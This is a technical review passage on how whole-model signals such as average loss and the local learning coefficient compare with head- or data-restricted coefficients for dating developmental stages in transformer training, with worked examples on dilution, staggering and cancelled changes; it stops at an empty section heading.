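# Whole-Model and Component-Restricted Signals for Timing Transitions in Transformer Training

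## Training stages and the signals used to date them

The transformer, the neural-network design behind almost all current language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many thousands of small steps. Models learn abilities in a rough order. For example, a small model learns which words commonly follow each other well before it can repeat a name from earlier in the same text. To date such changes, researchers compute a quantity at intervals during training and look for the steps at which its curve flattens or turns. A *whole-model signal* uses all the weights and the full training distribution, and the most familiar example is the average loss. A *component-restricted signal* is the same kind of quantity computed with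 only one part of the weights free to vary, only one kind of data, or both. The question is whether the two kinds of signal give the same dates.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) follows two attention heads, 1:6 and 1:7, in a much-studied small model. Both end training as *induction heads*, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Their final jobs are nearly the same, but they develop at different times. A signal restricted to each head and measured on computer code turns several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. The researchers found the same order when they disabled each head in turn and measured how much the model still gained from a long context. The average loss keeps falling without separating the two events, and Wang and colleagues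 remark that development of this kind may be "hidden" from the training loss.

### Heads, layers and the loss

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, describe the stack of these vectors, called the *residual stream*, as a shared workspace that every component reads from and adds its output to. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights to the current token and every earlier one, uses them to combine information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position's vector. A *layer* contains several heads that run in parallel, and heads in a later layer can read what earlier heads wrote. Most transformers also have an MLP in each layer, which processes each position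 separately. The label 1:6 means layer 1, head 6, with both counts starting at zero, so head 1:6 is in the second layer.

Induction needs both layers. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends to the token before the current one and writes that information into the residual stream. The induction head in the second layer can then attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copy the token at that position. If a story has already mentioned "Dursley", which a small vocabulary splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", the two heads let the model guess "urs" after the next "D".

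The training objective is the *next-token loss*. At each position, the model assigns a probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss there is −log p. This is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p is one half and 4.6 nats when p is one hundredth. The loss ℓ_n(w) of a model with weights w is the average over positions and over n texts. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some training step, and every signal discussed here is a curve over checkpoints. A *stage boundary* is a training step at which such a curve has a plateau, peak or turning point that researchers take to separate two periods of development.

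### The local learning coefficient

The loss measures how well the model predicts, but two checkpoints with the same loss can differ greatly in how tightly the data constrain their weights. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures this. The idea comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to a single trained network.

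Take weights w* at a local minimum of the loss and a small ball of weight settings around them. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of those settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and it does so as a power of ε:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, which does not affect the exponent.) Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that are twice as close to the minimum loss. A lower LLC means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much.

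Two models, each with a single weight w, illustrate this. If the loss is ℓ = w², it is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is ℓ = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001 the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the range of low-loss weights is ten times as wide for the quartic loss.

The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its *trace*, the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each single weight, measures total curvature.

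At the minimum, the second derivative of w² is 2 and that of w⁴ is 0. The second derivative is also 0 for a weight that has no effect on the loss, and such a weight adds nothing to the LLC. Curvature therefore does not distinguish a weight that matters a little from one that does not matter. Two losses can also have the same LLC but different curvature, as with w² and 100w², which both have an LLC of 1/2 although the second has a hundred times the curvature. Where the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their LLCs add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1, and a sum of d quadratic terms has an LLC of d/2.

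### Estimating it by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the coefficient from the average loss of perturbed weights:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w*))

Here E is an average over weights w drawn at random near w*, with probability proportional to exp(−nβ ℓ_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The factor nβ sets how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ sets how strongly they stay near the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues liken this to letting marbles fall into a valley close to its lowest point and noting the height at which each one settles. The draws come from a procedure called *stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which is ordinary training with two additions, a tether and noise:

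1. Start at the checkpoint's weights w*.
2. Take a small batch of text, compute the gradient of the loss on it, and move the weights slightly downhill.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
4. Add a little random Gaussian noise to every weight.
5. Record the loss on the batch and return to step 2.

After a few hundred rounds, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

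The one-weight examples show why this recovers the exponent. Without the tether, draws with probability proportional to exp(−nβ w²) have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

The strength of the tether, γ, affects the size of the estimate. For a purely quadratic loss, the closed formula from Ji and colleagues implies that a direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · nβμ/(γ + nβμ). *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100 for its two-layer language model, so a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute even half of its full ½. Steep directions contribute most of their ½, while shallow ones add little. Because the size of an estimate depends on these settings, comparisons are of little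 use unless the settings match.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimates against exact values in deep linear networks, a simplified family for which the theory gives those values, and found good agreement up to 100 million parameters. Exact values are not known for transformers, so Wang and colleagues rely only on how the heads' estimates rank, which they have reason to think matches the ranking of the true coefficients. The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in mid-training almost never is. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training once γ was large enough, but they leave the reason as an open problem. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different volume measure, partly to avoid the "ad-hoc" tether and the long sampling runs.

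Larger models also make it harder to keep the estimate local. In Pythia-1B, an openly released language model with about a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so an estimate made that way is hardly local. However, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that LLC-based estimates across the Pythia family correlate closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models can be compressed. That would be hard to explain if the estimates were mostly sampling noise.

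### The reference model and the plateau rule

Most of the direct evidence on head timing comes from one small model design, which Hoogland and colleagues trained and Wang and colleagues also used. It has two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. More than four fifths of its 3,355,016 parameters are in the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities. Each head has about 33,000 parameters, or one per cent of the total. The vocabulary is 5,000 tokens and the context is 1,024 tokens long. Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, about 5 billion tokens, on a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of English text and code. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and did most of their analysis on checkpoints 100 steps apart.

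At each analysed checkpoint they ran 20 independent SGLD chains of 200 steps. They reset the random seed each time, so that every checkpoint met the same batches and the same noise, which makes the curve smoother. The whole curve cost around 200 GPU-hours. They then placed stage boundaries by a fixed rule:

1. Smooth the LLC curve lightly by fitting a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical curve.
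2. Compute the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.
3. Mark a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a small tolerance.

Hoogland and colleagues motivate the rule by analogy with Bayesian inference, though gradient training is not Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner with n samples spreads its belief over weight settings, and Watanabe's formula gives each neighbourhood of settings a free energy of roughly nℓ_n(w*) + λ log n, where ℓ_n(w*) is the loss and λ is the LLC. Nearly all the belief goes to the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy. Suppose one neighbourhood has loss 3.0 and LLC 10, and another has loss 2.9 and LLC 40. With few samples, the first holds most of the belief. Past about 2,300 samples, belief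 jumps to the second, which has lower loss but is more complex. In this analogy, plateaus in the LLC are the pauses between jumps.

The rule needs no human judgment once its settings are fixed, but researchers have to choose those settings. Hoogland and colleagues list the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance. These settings affect some boundaries more than others. A peak or trough has zero slope in both ordinary and log time, but a point where the curve slows before rising again counts as a boundary only if its slope is within the chosen tolerance of zero.

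### The five whole-model stages

The rule divides the reference model's training into five stages, LM1 to LM5. The table gives the changes from the start of each stage to its end. Loss is measured on held-out text, in nats.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: which token tends to follow the current one |
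| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form; in-context learning appears |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The right-hand column is based on separate measurements. The model's predictions come closest to bigram statistics near the end of LM1, within 0.3 nats of the best possible match. Setting the position information to zero has no visible effect during LM1 but starts to hurt performance at the boundary with LM2. Previous-token attention scores rise over LM3 and LM4 in the two first-layer heads that later feed the induction heads. The score for in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text to predict later text) is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, and it drops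 during LM4.

These dates are less definite than they look in the table. The heads that later perform induction start reading from and writing to a shared part of the residual stream in LM2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. Whether the induction circuit "forms" in LM4 depends on which of these measurements is used to define its formation.

The loss alone would not give this division into stages. Because the stages differ so much in length, they are best compared by the change per doubling of the step count. The loss falls per doubling by about 0.43 nats in LM2, 0.47 in LM3 and 0.40 in LM4, so it is close to a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. The LLC rises by 7.9 per doubling in LM2, falls by 4.1 in LM3, and rises by 8.6 in LM4. The straight line holds only for stage averages, since Hoogland and colleagues mention a noticeable bump in the loss after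 the LM3 dip. But they contrast the language model with a second transformer, trained on synthetic linear-regression problems, whose loss curve clearly shows two of the stage boundaries. Hessian-based curves show some of the language model's boundaries but not others.

The LLC boundaries also differ in kind. Those at 6,500 and 8,500 steps are a peak and a trough. At 900 and 17,000 steps, the LLC rises on balance both before and after, so these boundaries look like the slowdowns for which the tolerance matters. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model from five random seeds and found LM1 to LM4 in every run. In three of the five runs, LM5 splits into two further stages, but late LLC estimates are noisy enough that the researchers draw no conclusion from the split.

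The fall in the LLC during LM3 has no agreed explanation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may cause it. The Bayesian free energy formula permits such a fall, since a lower λ at equal loss gives a lower free energy. However, they regard a full theory of these simplifying stages as an open problem.

They also do not present the five stages as a complete record. They expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to appear between plateaus, and they allow that other developments may not appear in the curve. For example, attention scores for the two induction heads both rise within LM4, a single stage of 8,500 steps, and the whole-model rule places no boundary between the two rises.

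## How a learning coefficient is restricted to one head or one kind of data

An LLC computed from all 3.4 million weights doesn't show which head has changed. Wang and colleagues restrict the calculation by letting only one head's weights vary, by measuring the loss on only one kind of text, or by doing both. They call the results the *weight-refined* and *data-refined* LLC (wrLLC and drLLC), referred to here as *weight-restricted* and *data-restricted*.

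### Freezing the rest of the model

Divide the model's weights w into v, the weights of the component of interest, and u, all the others. Write V and U for the spaces of values that v and u can take. A checkpoint is then a pair w* = (u*, v*). The calculation holds u at its checkpoint value u* and varies only v:

1. Choose a text distribution q′ and write ℓ′ for the average loss on it.
2. Take a ball B of settings of v around v*, small enough that none of them has a lower loss than v*.
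3. For a tolerance ε, let vol(ε) be the volume of the settings v in B for which ℓ′(u*, v) exceeds ℓ′(u*, v*) by less than ε.
4. Halve the tolerance and find the factor by which this volume shrinks, in the limit of small ε.

The restricted coefficient is the number of halvings of volume per halving of tolerance:

λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(ε/2) / vol(ε)] as ε → 0

The LLC is weight-restricted when V contains only one head's weights and q′ is the full training distribution q. It is data-restricted when V contains every weight and q′ is computer code. It is the ordinary LLC when V contains every weight and q′ is q.

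The whole model, including the frozen weights, still processes each text, and ℓ′ is the whole model's next-token loss. The coefficient of a first-layer head therefore depends on every way later heads use its output.

The estimate again comes from sampling, but the draws now have probability proportional to

exp(−nβ ℓ′_n(u*, v) − (γ/2)‖v − v*‖²)

and the estimate is nβ(E[ℓ′_n(u*, v)] − ℓ′_n(u*, v*)). Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, express the same restriction with a factor δ(u − u*), which removes every setting in which u differs from its checkpoint value.

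An SGLD step is a list of changes, one for each weight. Wang and colleagues add one operation to the sampler, which projects each step onto V. This keeps the changes to the chosen head and sets all the others to zero. They draw the texts for both the gradients and the recorded losses from q′.

Wang and colleagues interpret the weight-restricted LLC as the information in a head about all the patterns in the training data. Information here means the extra bits that the LLC counts for the head's weights alone, with all other weights known. Restricting the data as well gives the head's information about the patterns in q′. They therefore predicted that a head memorizing word sequences rare in code would have a lower coefficient on code than on the full distribution, and that an induction head would have a higher one, because code repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions held in the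 trained model.

### When the data are not the training data

Step 2 requires the checkpoint to be a local minimum of ℓ′, at least with respect to v. This assumption is doubtful in mid-training, and more so when q′ differs from the training distribution. For a model trained on mixed text, some small change to the weights would usually improve its predictions on code at the expense of other text.

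For example, suppose the checkpoint is at v* = 0, but the loss on code is (v − 0.2)². The exponent at the true minimum, v = 0.2, is 1/2. With nβ = 30 and no tether, the sampler settles around 0.2 and the estimate is 0.5 − 30 × 0.04 = −0.7. A tether of strength γ = 200 keeps the draws closer to zero, but the estimate is still −0.37. A data-restricted estimate can therefore fall either because the weights matter less for that kind of data or because the checkpoint has more room to improve on that data.

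Baker and colleagues change the data more gently. They replace a tenth of the training text with text from another source and estimate how the average loss under perturbation of one component would respond. They call this response a *susceptibility* and describe it as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the idea to a model that learns to predict colliding particles. As the model learns to handle collisions, the susceptibility restricted to attention heads changes sign quickly, while the full-model susceptibility stays flat. This is direct evidence, outside language, that restricting a quantity to some of the weights can reveal a transition that does not show up when all the weights vary.

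### A trained model as the data source

The distribution q′ can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer version of their transformer for this purpose. It can learn which token tends to follow another, and skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. It cannot form the induction circuit because it has only one layer.

If M is the one-layer model and f_w is the two-layer model with weights w, the new loss is the average over positions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

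KL(M‖f_w) = Σ M(t) log [M(t) / f_w(t)]

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Wang and colleagues chose this form for computational reasons. It has the same effect as averaging the ordinary loss over next tokens drawn from M, because the two losses differ only by the entropy of M. That entropy does not depend on w, so it cancels when the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint.

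The resulting coefficient measures a component's information about patterns simple enough for one layer to predict. Wang and colleagues compared it with the ordinary weight-restricted LLC to look for heads whose information about simple patterns falls as more complex ones develop. They also used a zero-layer model, which can predict only from the current token, as a data source for the full model's data-restricted LLC.

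The local-minimum assumption is weakest here. Once the two-layer model has learned induction, its better predictions count as errors because they differ from M's. Suppose the two-layer model gives probability 0.9 to "urs" after a repeated "D", M gives it 0.1, and both give the rest to the same other token. The divergence at that position is 1.76 nats, and damage to the induction heads would reduce it. A late decline in this coefficient is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than an early one. Wang and colleagues checked their interpretation with ablations.

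### Restricted coefficients do not add up to the whole

The heads' coefficients are not shares of the whole-model LLC, so adding them up does not show which head caused a change in the total. Three losses constructed for illustration show why. Each has two weights and its minimum at the origin, and the frozen weight is held at zero.

| Loss | u alone | v alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
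| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

If the loss is u² + v², each weight affects it independently, and the restricted learning coefficients add up to the full one. If the loss is (u + v)², a rise in u can cancel an equal fall in v, so every point on the line u + v = 0 has zero loss. Freezing either weight prevents this cancellation, so both restricted coefficients include the same constraint, and their sum counts it twice. The same could happen with two heads that write the same information to the residual stream.

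For u²v², freezing u at zero makes the loss zero for every v. The low-loss volume does not shrink at all, so the coefficient is 0. When both weights vary, the low-loss region is a cross around the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, its area is

4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε))

The exponent is therefore 1/2. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives a general rule for products of powers. The coefficient is one over the largest power, so w₁²w₂⁴ has coefficient 1/4. For losses that are not simple sums or products, *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables.

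The product example also shows how much a restricted coefficient depends on the weights outside the component. If the frozen weight u* moves from 0 to 1 while v stays at 0, the loss along v changes from zero to v², and the coefficient of v jumps from 0 to 1/2. The coefficient for both weights together is 1/2 at either point. A head's curve can therefore turn because of a change elsewhere in the model, even if the whole-model coefficient stays the same.

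In a trained network, the LLC restricted to one component can be low because of a parameter outside that component. In *Measuring Dead Directions*, Shirodkar (2026) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with seven different optimizers. Under one optimizer, the gain upstream of the MLP, which scales its input, shrank to 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the MLP received the same input whatever the tokens were. The LLC restricted to that MLP had a median of 0.4 over three seeds, against 17 to 756 under the other optimizers. The LLC restricted to the attention block was 230 under the same optimizer, so comparing the two correctly identifies the MLP as the inactive part.

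A part can even have a higher coefficient than the whole. One example is the loss (v₁² + v₂² + v₃² − u)². With u frozen at 0, this is the fourth power of the distance from the origin in three dimensions, so the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^(3/4) and the coefficient is 3/4. If u can vary too, it can cancel the other three terms, so only one combination of the four weights is constrained and the coefficient is 1/2. For the corresponding exponents over complex numbers, a theorem called inversion of adjunction shows that the part's exponent cannot be higher than the whole's. Network weights are real, and Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives examples in which this rule fails over the real numbers.

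For an eight-layer transformer trained on arithmetic, Shirodkar's estimate was surprisingly higher for one MLP block (147) than for the whole model (117). This may reflect the true geometry, but it may also come from the sampler. If the loss were exactly quadratic and the sampling settings were the same, a part's estimate could not exceed the whole's. When Shirodkar restricted the sampler further, to a single inactive unit, the estimate was negative and no settings made it converge, so the practical lower limit on restriction lies somewhere between a unit and a block.

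In the reference model, adding up the heads' coefficients would leave out the token and position tables, which hold most of the weights. To date transitions, one can compare the shapes of the head curves with the shape of the whole-model curve without assuming that the heights add.

### Sampling settings and cost

For each estimate, Wang and colleagues ran four independent chains of 200 draws and kept every draw, including the early ones. They used a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30 and a localization strength γ = 200. With these settings, each step of the update rule given by Lau and colleagues adds random noise of about 0.03 to every free weight and pulls the weight a tenth of the way back to its checkpoint value. A weight with no effect on the loss wanders about 0.07 from that value.

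Hoogland and colleagues used a lower nβ and a weaker tether for the whole-model curve, so the heights of the two sets of curves are not comparable. Baker and colleagues later used nearly the same settings as Wang and colleagues on the same model design, but with γ = 300.

No theorem guarantees that the sampler converges for networks like these. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) note that the known guarantees assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, which even linear networks with two or more layers violate. They tested five samplers against the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, and sampling still recovered useful local information in models of up to about 100 million parameters. A variant of SGLD that rescales the step for each weight performed best, but the head curves come from plain SGLD.

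Lau and colleagues estimate that each draw takes roughly as much compute as one training step. Four chains of 200 draws therefore take about 800 steps per estimate, or 12,800 for all sixteen heads at one checkpoint on one kind of data. Freezing most of the weights saves little compute because every step still runs the text through the full model. Each new kind of data requires new chains because the draws depend on q′.

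Susceptibilities require less sampling because the same draws can be used for every data source. Baker and colleagues needed about 200 GPU-hours to compute them for every head of the small model at 29 checkpoints, on more than a dozen data sources. Computing them for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b at a single checkpoint cost around $5,000.

### Weight perturbation and ablation

Ablation is the usual way to measure a head's importance. Researchers replace the head's output with zero, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on a different input, and record how much the loss rises. The weight-restricted estimate is also an average rise in loss, multiplied by nβ. Wang and colleagues note that it can be seen as a kind of ablation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) likens the estimator to "expected sharpness", an older measure of how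 much random changes to the weights raise the loss.

Ablation replaces a head's activations, the values it produces on a given text, and removes the head's contribution entirely. The LLC estimator instead changes the weights that produce those values, by the small amounts typical under the sampling distribution.

Suppose a head multiplies a fixed signal by v, and the loss is (v − v*)². The restricted coefficient is 1/2 for any v*. Ablating the head by replacing its output with zero raises the loss by v*², which is 0.01 if v* = 0.1 and 9 if v* = 3. The coefficient measures how tightly the data constrain the head's weights. The model could therefore come to depend more on the head's output, which ablation measures, without any change in the coefficient.

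Neither method lets the rest of the model adapt. If the loss is (u + v − 2)² and both weights are 1, setting v to 0 raises the loss to 1, although retraining u to 2 would bring it back to zero. Either method can therefore make a head look indispensable even if another head could learn to replace it.

Ablation needs no sampling and takes much less compute, but researchers must choose a replacement value without a theory to guide them. In Wang and colleagues' model, ablating heads by substituting outputs from other inputs gave a final ranking very close to the one from weight-restricted LLC, although each method separated some heads that the other did not. Baker and colleagues compared their susceptibilities with ablation token by token and found very little correlation. Two methods can therefore rank heads similarly but differ widely on which tokens a head affects.

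## How a local change reaches a whole-model signal or disappears from it

The average loss and the whole-model LLC combine an abrupt change in one head with everything else the model is learning at the time. In a *hidden transition*, the change is abrupt in a restricted signal while the whole-model signal stays smooth or flat. This happens if the change affects too few tokens, overlaps with other changes, is canceled by an opposite change, or only shifts a role from one component to another.

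### Dilution

The average loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose a head learns something that lowers the loss on 2% of tokens by 1 nat each, making the correct token 2.7 times as probable as before. The average loss then falls by 0.02 nats. Over all of LM3, the reference model's loss fell by 0.18 nats. At that pace, ordinary learning lowers the loss by 0.02 nats in about 220 steps.

Measurement noise is about as large as the drop. A training batch for the reference model holds about 100,000 tokens. If their losses were independent with a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the batch average would have a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the true figure is probably higher. Using the same held-out tokens at every checkpoint removes most of this noise, but the drop is still small compared with the effect of everything else the model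 learns.

An attention head can improve predictions for much of the text yet barely lower the average loss if those tokens were already easy to predict, because a token's loss can't fall below zero. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, recorded the loss of Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average, which came mainly from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats).

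In theory the LLC does not have this weakness. Rescaling a loss leaves the exponent unchanged, as with w² and 100w², so a weight that matters only for rare tokens still counts in full. In the small regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained alongside their language model, the LLC changed substantially even when the loss barely did. While the model acquired in-context learning, its loss fell by 2.21 and its LLC rose by 149. In a later stage, as it specialized to its training distribution, the loss fell by only 0.05 but the LLC fell by 44.

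In practice, the tether in the sampler brings back some of the dilution. For example, a direction in weight space might affect only the 2% of tokens and have a curvature of 20 when the loss is measured on those tokens alone. With the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for the language model, it would add 0.41 to an LLC estimate made on those tokens. On the full distribution, its curvature would be only 0.4 and it would add 0.04. Matching the LLC's fall over LM3 would take about four such directions on those tokens, or about forty on the full distribution. This is one reason to restrict the data as well as the weights.

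### Staggered timing

A drop that is large enough to show on its own can still merge with its neighbours. A simple model of an abrupt improvement is a logistic curve, in which the loss falls by Δ around step τ. The rate of fall is a single pulse:

(Δ/4s) · sech²((t − τ)/2s)

Here s is the time scale, and the drop goes from 10% to 90% complete in about 4.4s. Now add two equal drops whose centres are d steps apart. Halfway between them, the combined rate has a dip if each pulse curves upwards at that point, and a peak if each curves downwards. The function sech²(x) changes from one to the other where tanh²(x) = 1/3, and the halfway point corresponds to x = d/4s. The rate therefore has two separate peaks only if

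d > 4 · artanh(1/√3) · s ≈ 2.63s

For example, with s = 1,000 steps, two drops 2,500 steps apart produce one peak. Separate curves for the two components would still give two dates.

The plateau rule needs a wider gap, because the slope between the two steps must also fall below the tolerance. For two equal steps in an otherwise flat curve, and a tolerance of a tenth of the peak slope, the centres must be about 8.7s apart. Adding more steps smooths the curve further. In an endless row of equal steps, the slope varies by about 14% on either side of its average when the steps are 4s apart, and by about 0.2% when they are 2s apart.

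The two induction heads in the reference model are a small example of such merging. Their separate curves on code turn at different times, but when Wang and colleagues let the weights of both heads vary together, they reported a single critical point, which coincided with the end of the drop in the in-context learning score. The joint measurement therefore lost one of the two dates, even though it added only one head.

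The idea that a smooth curve can be a sum of transitions is older than this work. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training of a linear network with two layers of weights. Such a network learns separate *modes*, which are patterns of association such as the one that distinguishes animals from plants. From a small starting value ε, a mode with final strength k grows along a logistic curve and comes within ε of k after a time of about

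(T/k) · ln(k/ε)

where T is a constant set by the learning rate and the number of examples. With ε = 0.001, modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 take 2.1T, 3.8T and 6.9T, which gives clearly separate steps. But modes of strength 2 and 1.8 have rises centred only 0.18T apart, about 0.7 of their time scale, so they look like one. If the network has a single layer of weights, every mode approaches its final value exponentially from the start, so the delayed, abrupt steps come from depth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, cite this theory as support for looking for transitions under smooth stretches of loss, which they do with a method called POLCA that splits each example's loss change by direction in weight space.

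Michaud and colleagues applied the same reasoning to skills of very unequal frequency. Their quantization model divides what a network knows into *quanta*, skills that it either has or has not learned. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) condenses the model into one line:

loss ≈ Σ pᵢ, summed over the quanta not yet learned

where pᵢ is the frequency with which prediction needs quantum i. If the k-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and the network learns the most common ones first, the loss remaining after n quanta is proportional to n^−α. That is a smooth power law made entirely of jumps.

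Michaud and colleagues tested this on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three specific bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The hundredth subtask makes up about 0.055% of the examples, so going from guessing to a perfect score on it lowers the average loss by less than 0.0004 nats. Both dilution and staggering therefore smooth the overall loss here.

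Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing on 64 two-bit parity tasks. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as the median task's transition, and the loss on more frequent tasks tended to drop earlier (the rank correlation was −0.80). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of real text and fitted a sigmoid to the loss of each validation token over training. The fitted drops had similar shapes but happened at very different times. Combining one average drop shape with the distribution of times was enough to reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell. Each token's loss also tended to drop at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that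 the timing depends mainly on the text.

This is good evidence that different tokens improve at different times, but weaker evidence that each token has a single abrupt transition. A sigmoid fit picks out one main event even when a token improves in several steps, and Wang, Yang and colleagues use it only as a simple way to do that. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, and they call such tokens *polygenic*, after traits that depend on many genes. They compared model sizes, not training steps, so the two results do not directly conflict. Neither result identifies the heads behind a token's improvement.

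The simple sum also leaves out dependencies between skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that work on the quantization hypothesis typically treats skills as independent contributions. Induction is a counterexample, since an induction head needs a previous-token head. In a second experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one that all the tasks shared. One task's loss plateaued at about half a bit after the network learned the task's own parity, then collapsed when the network learned the shared one. A shared prerequisite can make the losses on many tasks drop at the same time, which makes the drop visible in the average.

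### Opposed changes

Some tokens get worse while others improve, and the average records only the difference. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured the cancellation in language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. For a pair of checkpoints, let M be the average size of the change in a token's loss, ignoring its sign, and D the fraction of this change that cancels. The change in average loss is then

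|ΔL| = M(1 − D)

When the models' progress slowed abruptly early in training, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which reduces progress by a factor of 1.5, and D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which reduces it by a factor of 10. With M = 0.5 and D = 0.95, improvements total 0.2625 nats per token and deteriorations total 0.2375, so the average loss falls by only 0.025. D was lower when Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints further apart, so part of the cancellation comes from short-term fluctuation rather than a lasting exchange between skills.

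Something similar can happen to an LLC curve. When Wang and colleagues used the one-layer model as the data source, the coefficients of the first-layer *multigram heads*, which mainly memorize common token sequences, began to fall during LM3, while those of second-layer heads rose.

A constructed example shows the effect on a stage boundary. One group of heads lowers the LLC by 4 along a logistic curve centred on step 7,000, with a time scale of a quarter of a doubling in the step count, while the rest of the model raises it at a steady rate. The example assumes that the two contributions add, although restricted coefficients generally do not. The group's contribution is the same in every row of the table.

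| Steady rise per doubling | Peak at step | Trough at step | Depth of dip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,400 | 11,000 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 9,500 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5,800 | 8,500 | 0.35 |
| 5 | none | none | none |

A faster rise elsewhere makes the dip shallower, with a later peak and an earlier trough. Both turning points disappear once the rise exceeds 4 per doubling, which is the fastest rate of the fall. At 5 per doubling, the curve slows to a slope of 1 per doubling around step 7,000, so the plateau rule would place one boundary there if its tolerance were above 1 and none otherwise.

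The LM3 dip in the reference model could disappear this way. The LLC fell by an average of 4.1 per doubling during that stage and rose about twice as fast in the stages before and after it. An additional rise during LM3, at half the rate seen in those neighboring stages, would cancel the dip on average, even if the heads responsible for it changed exactly as before.

### Role handover

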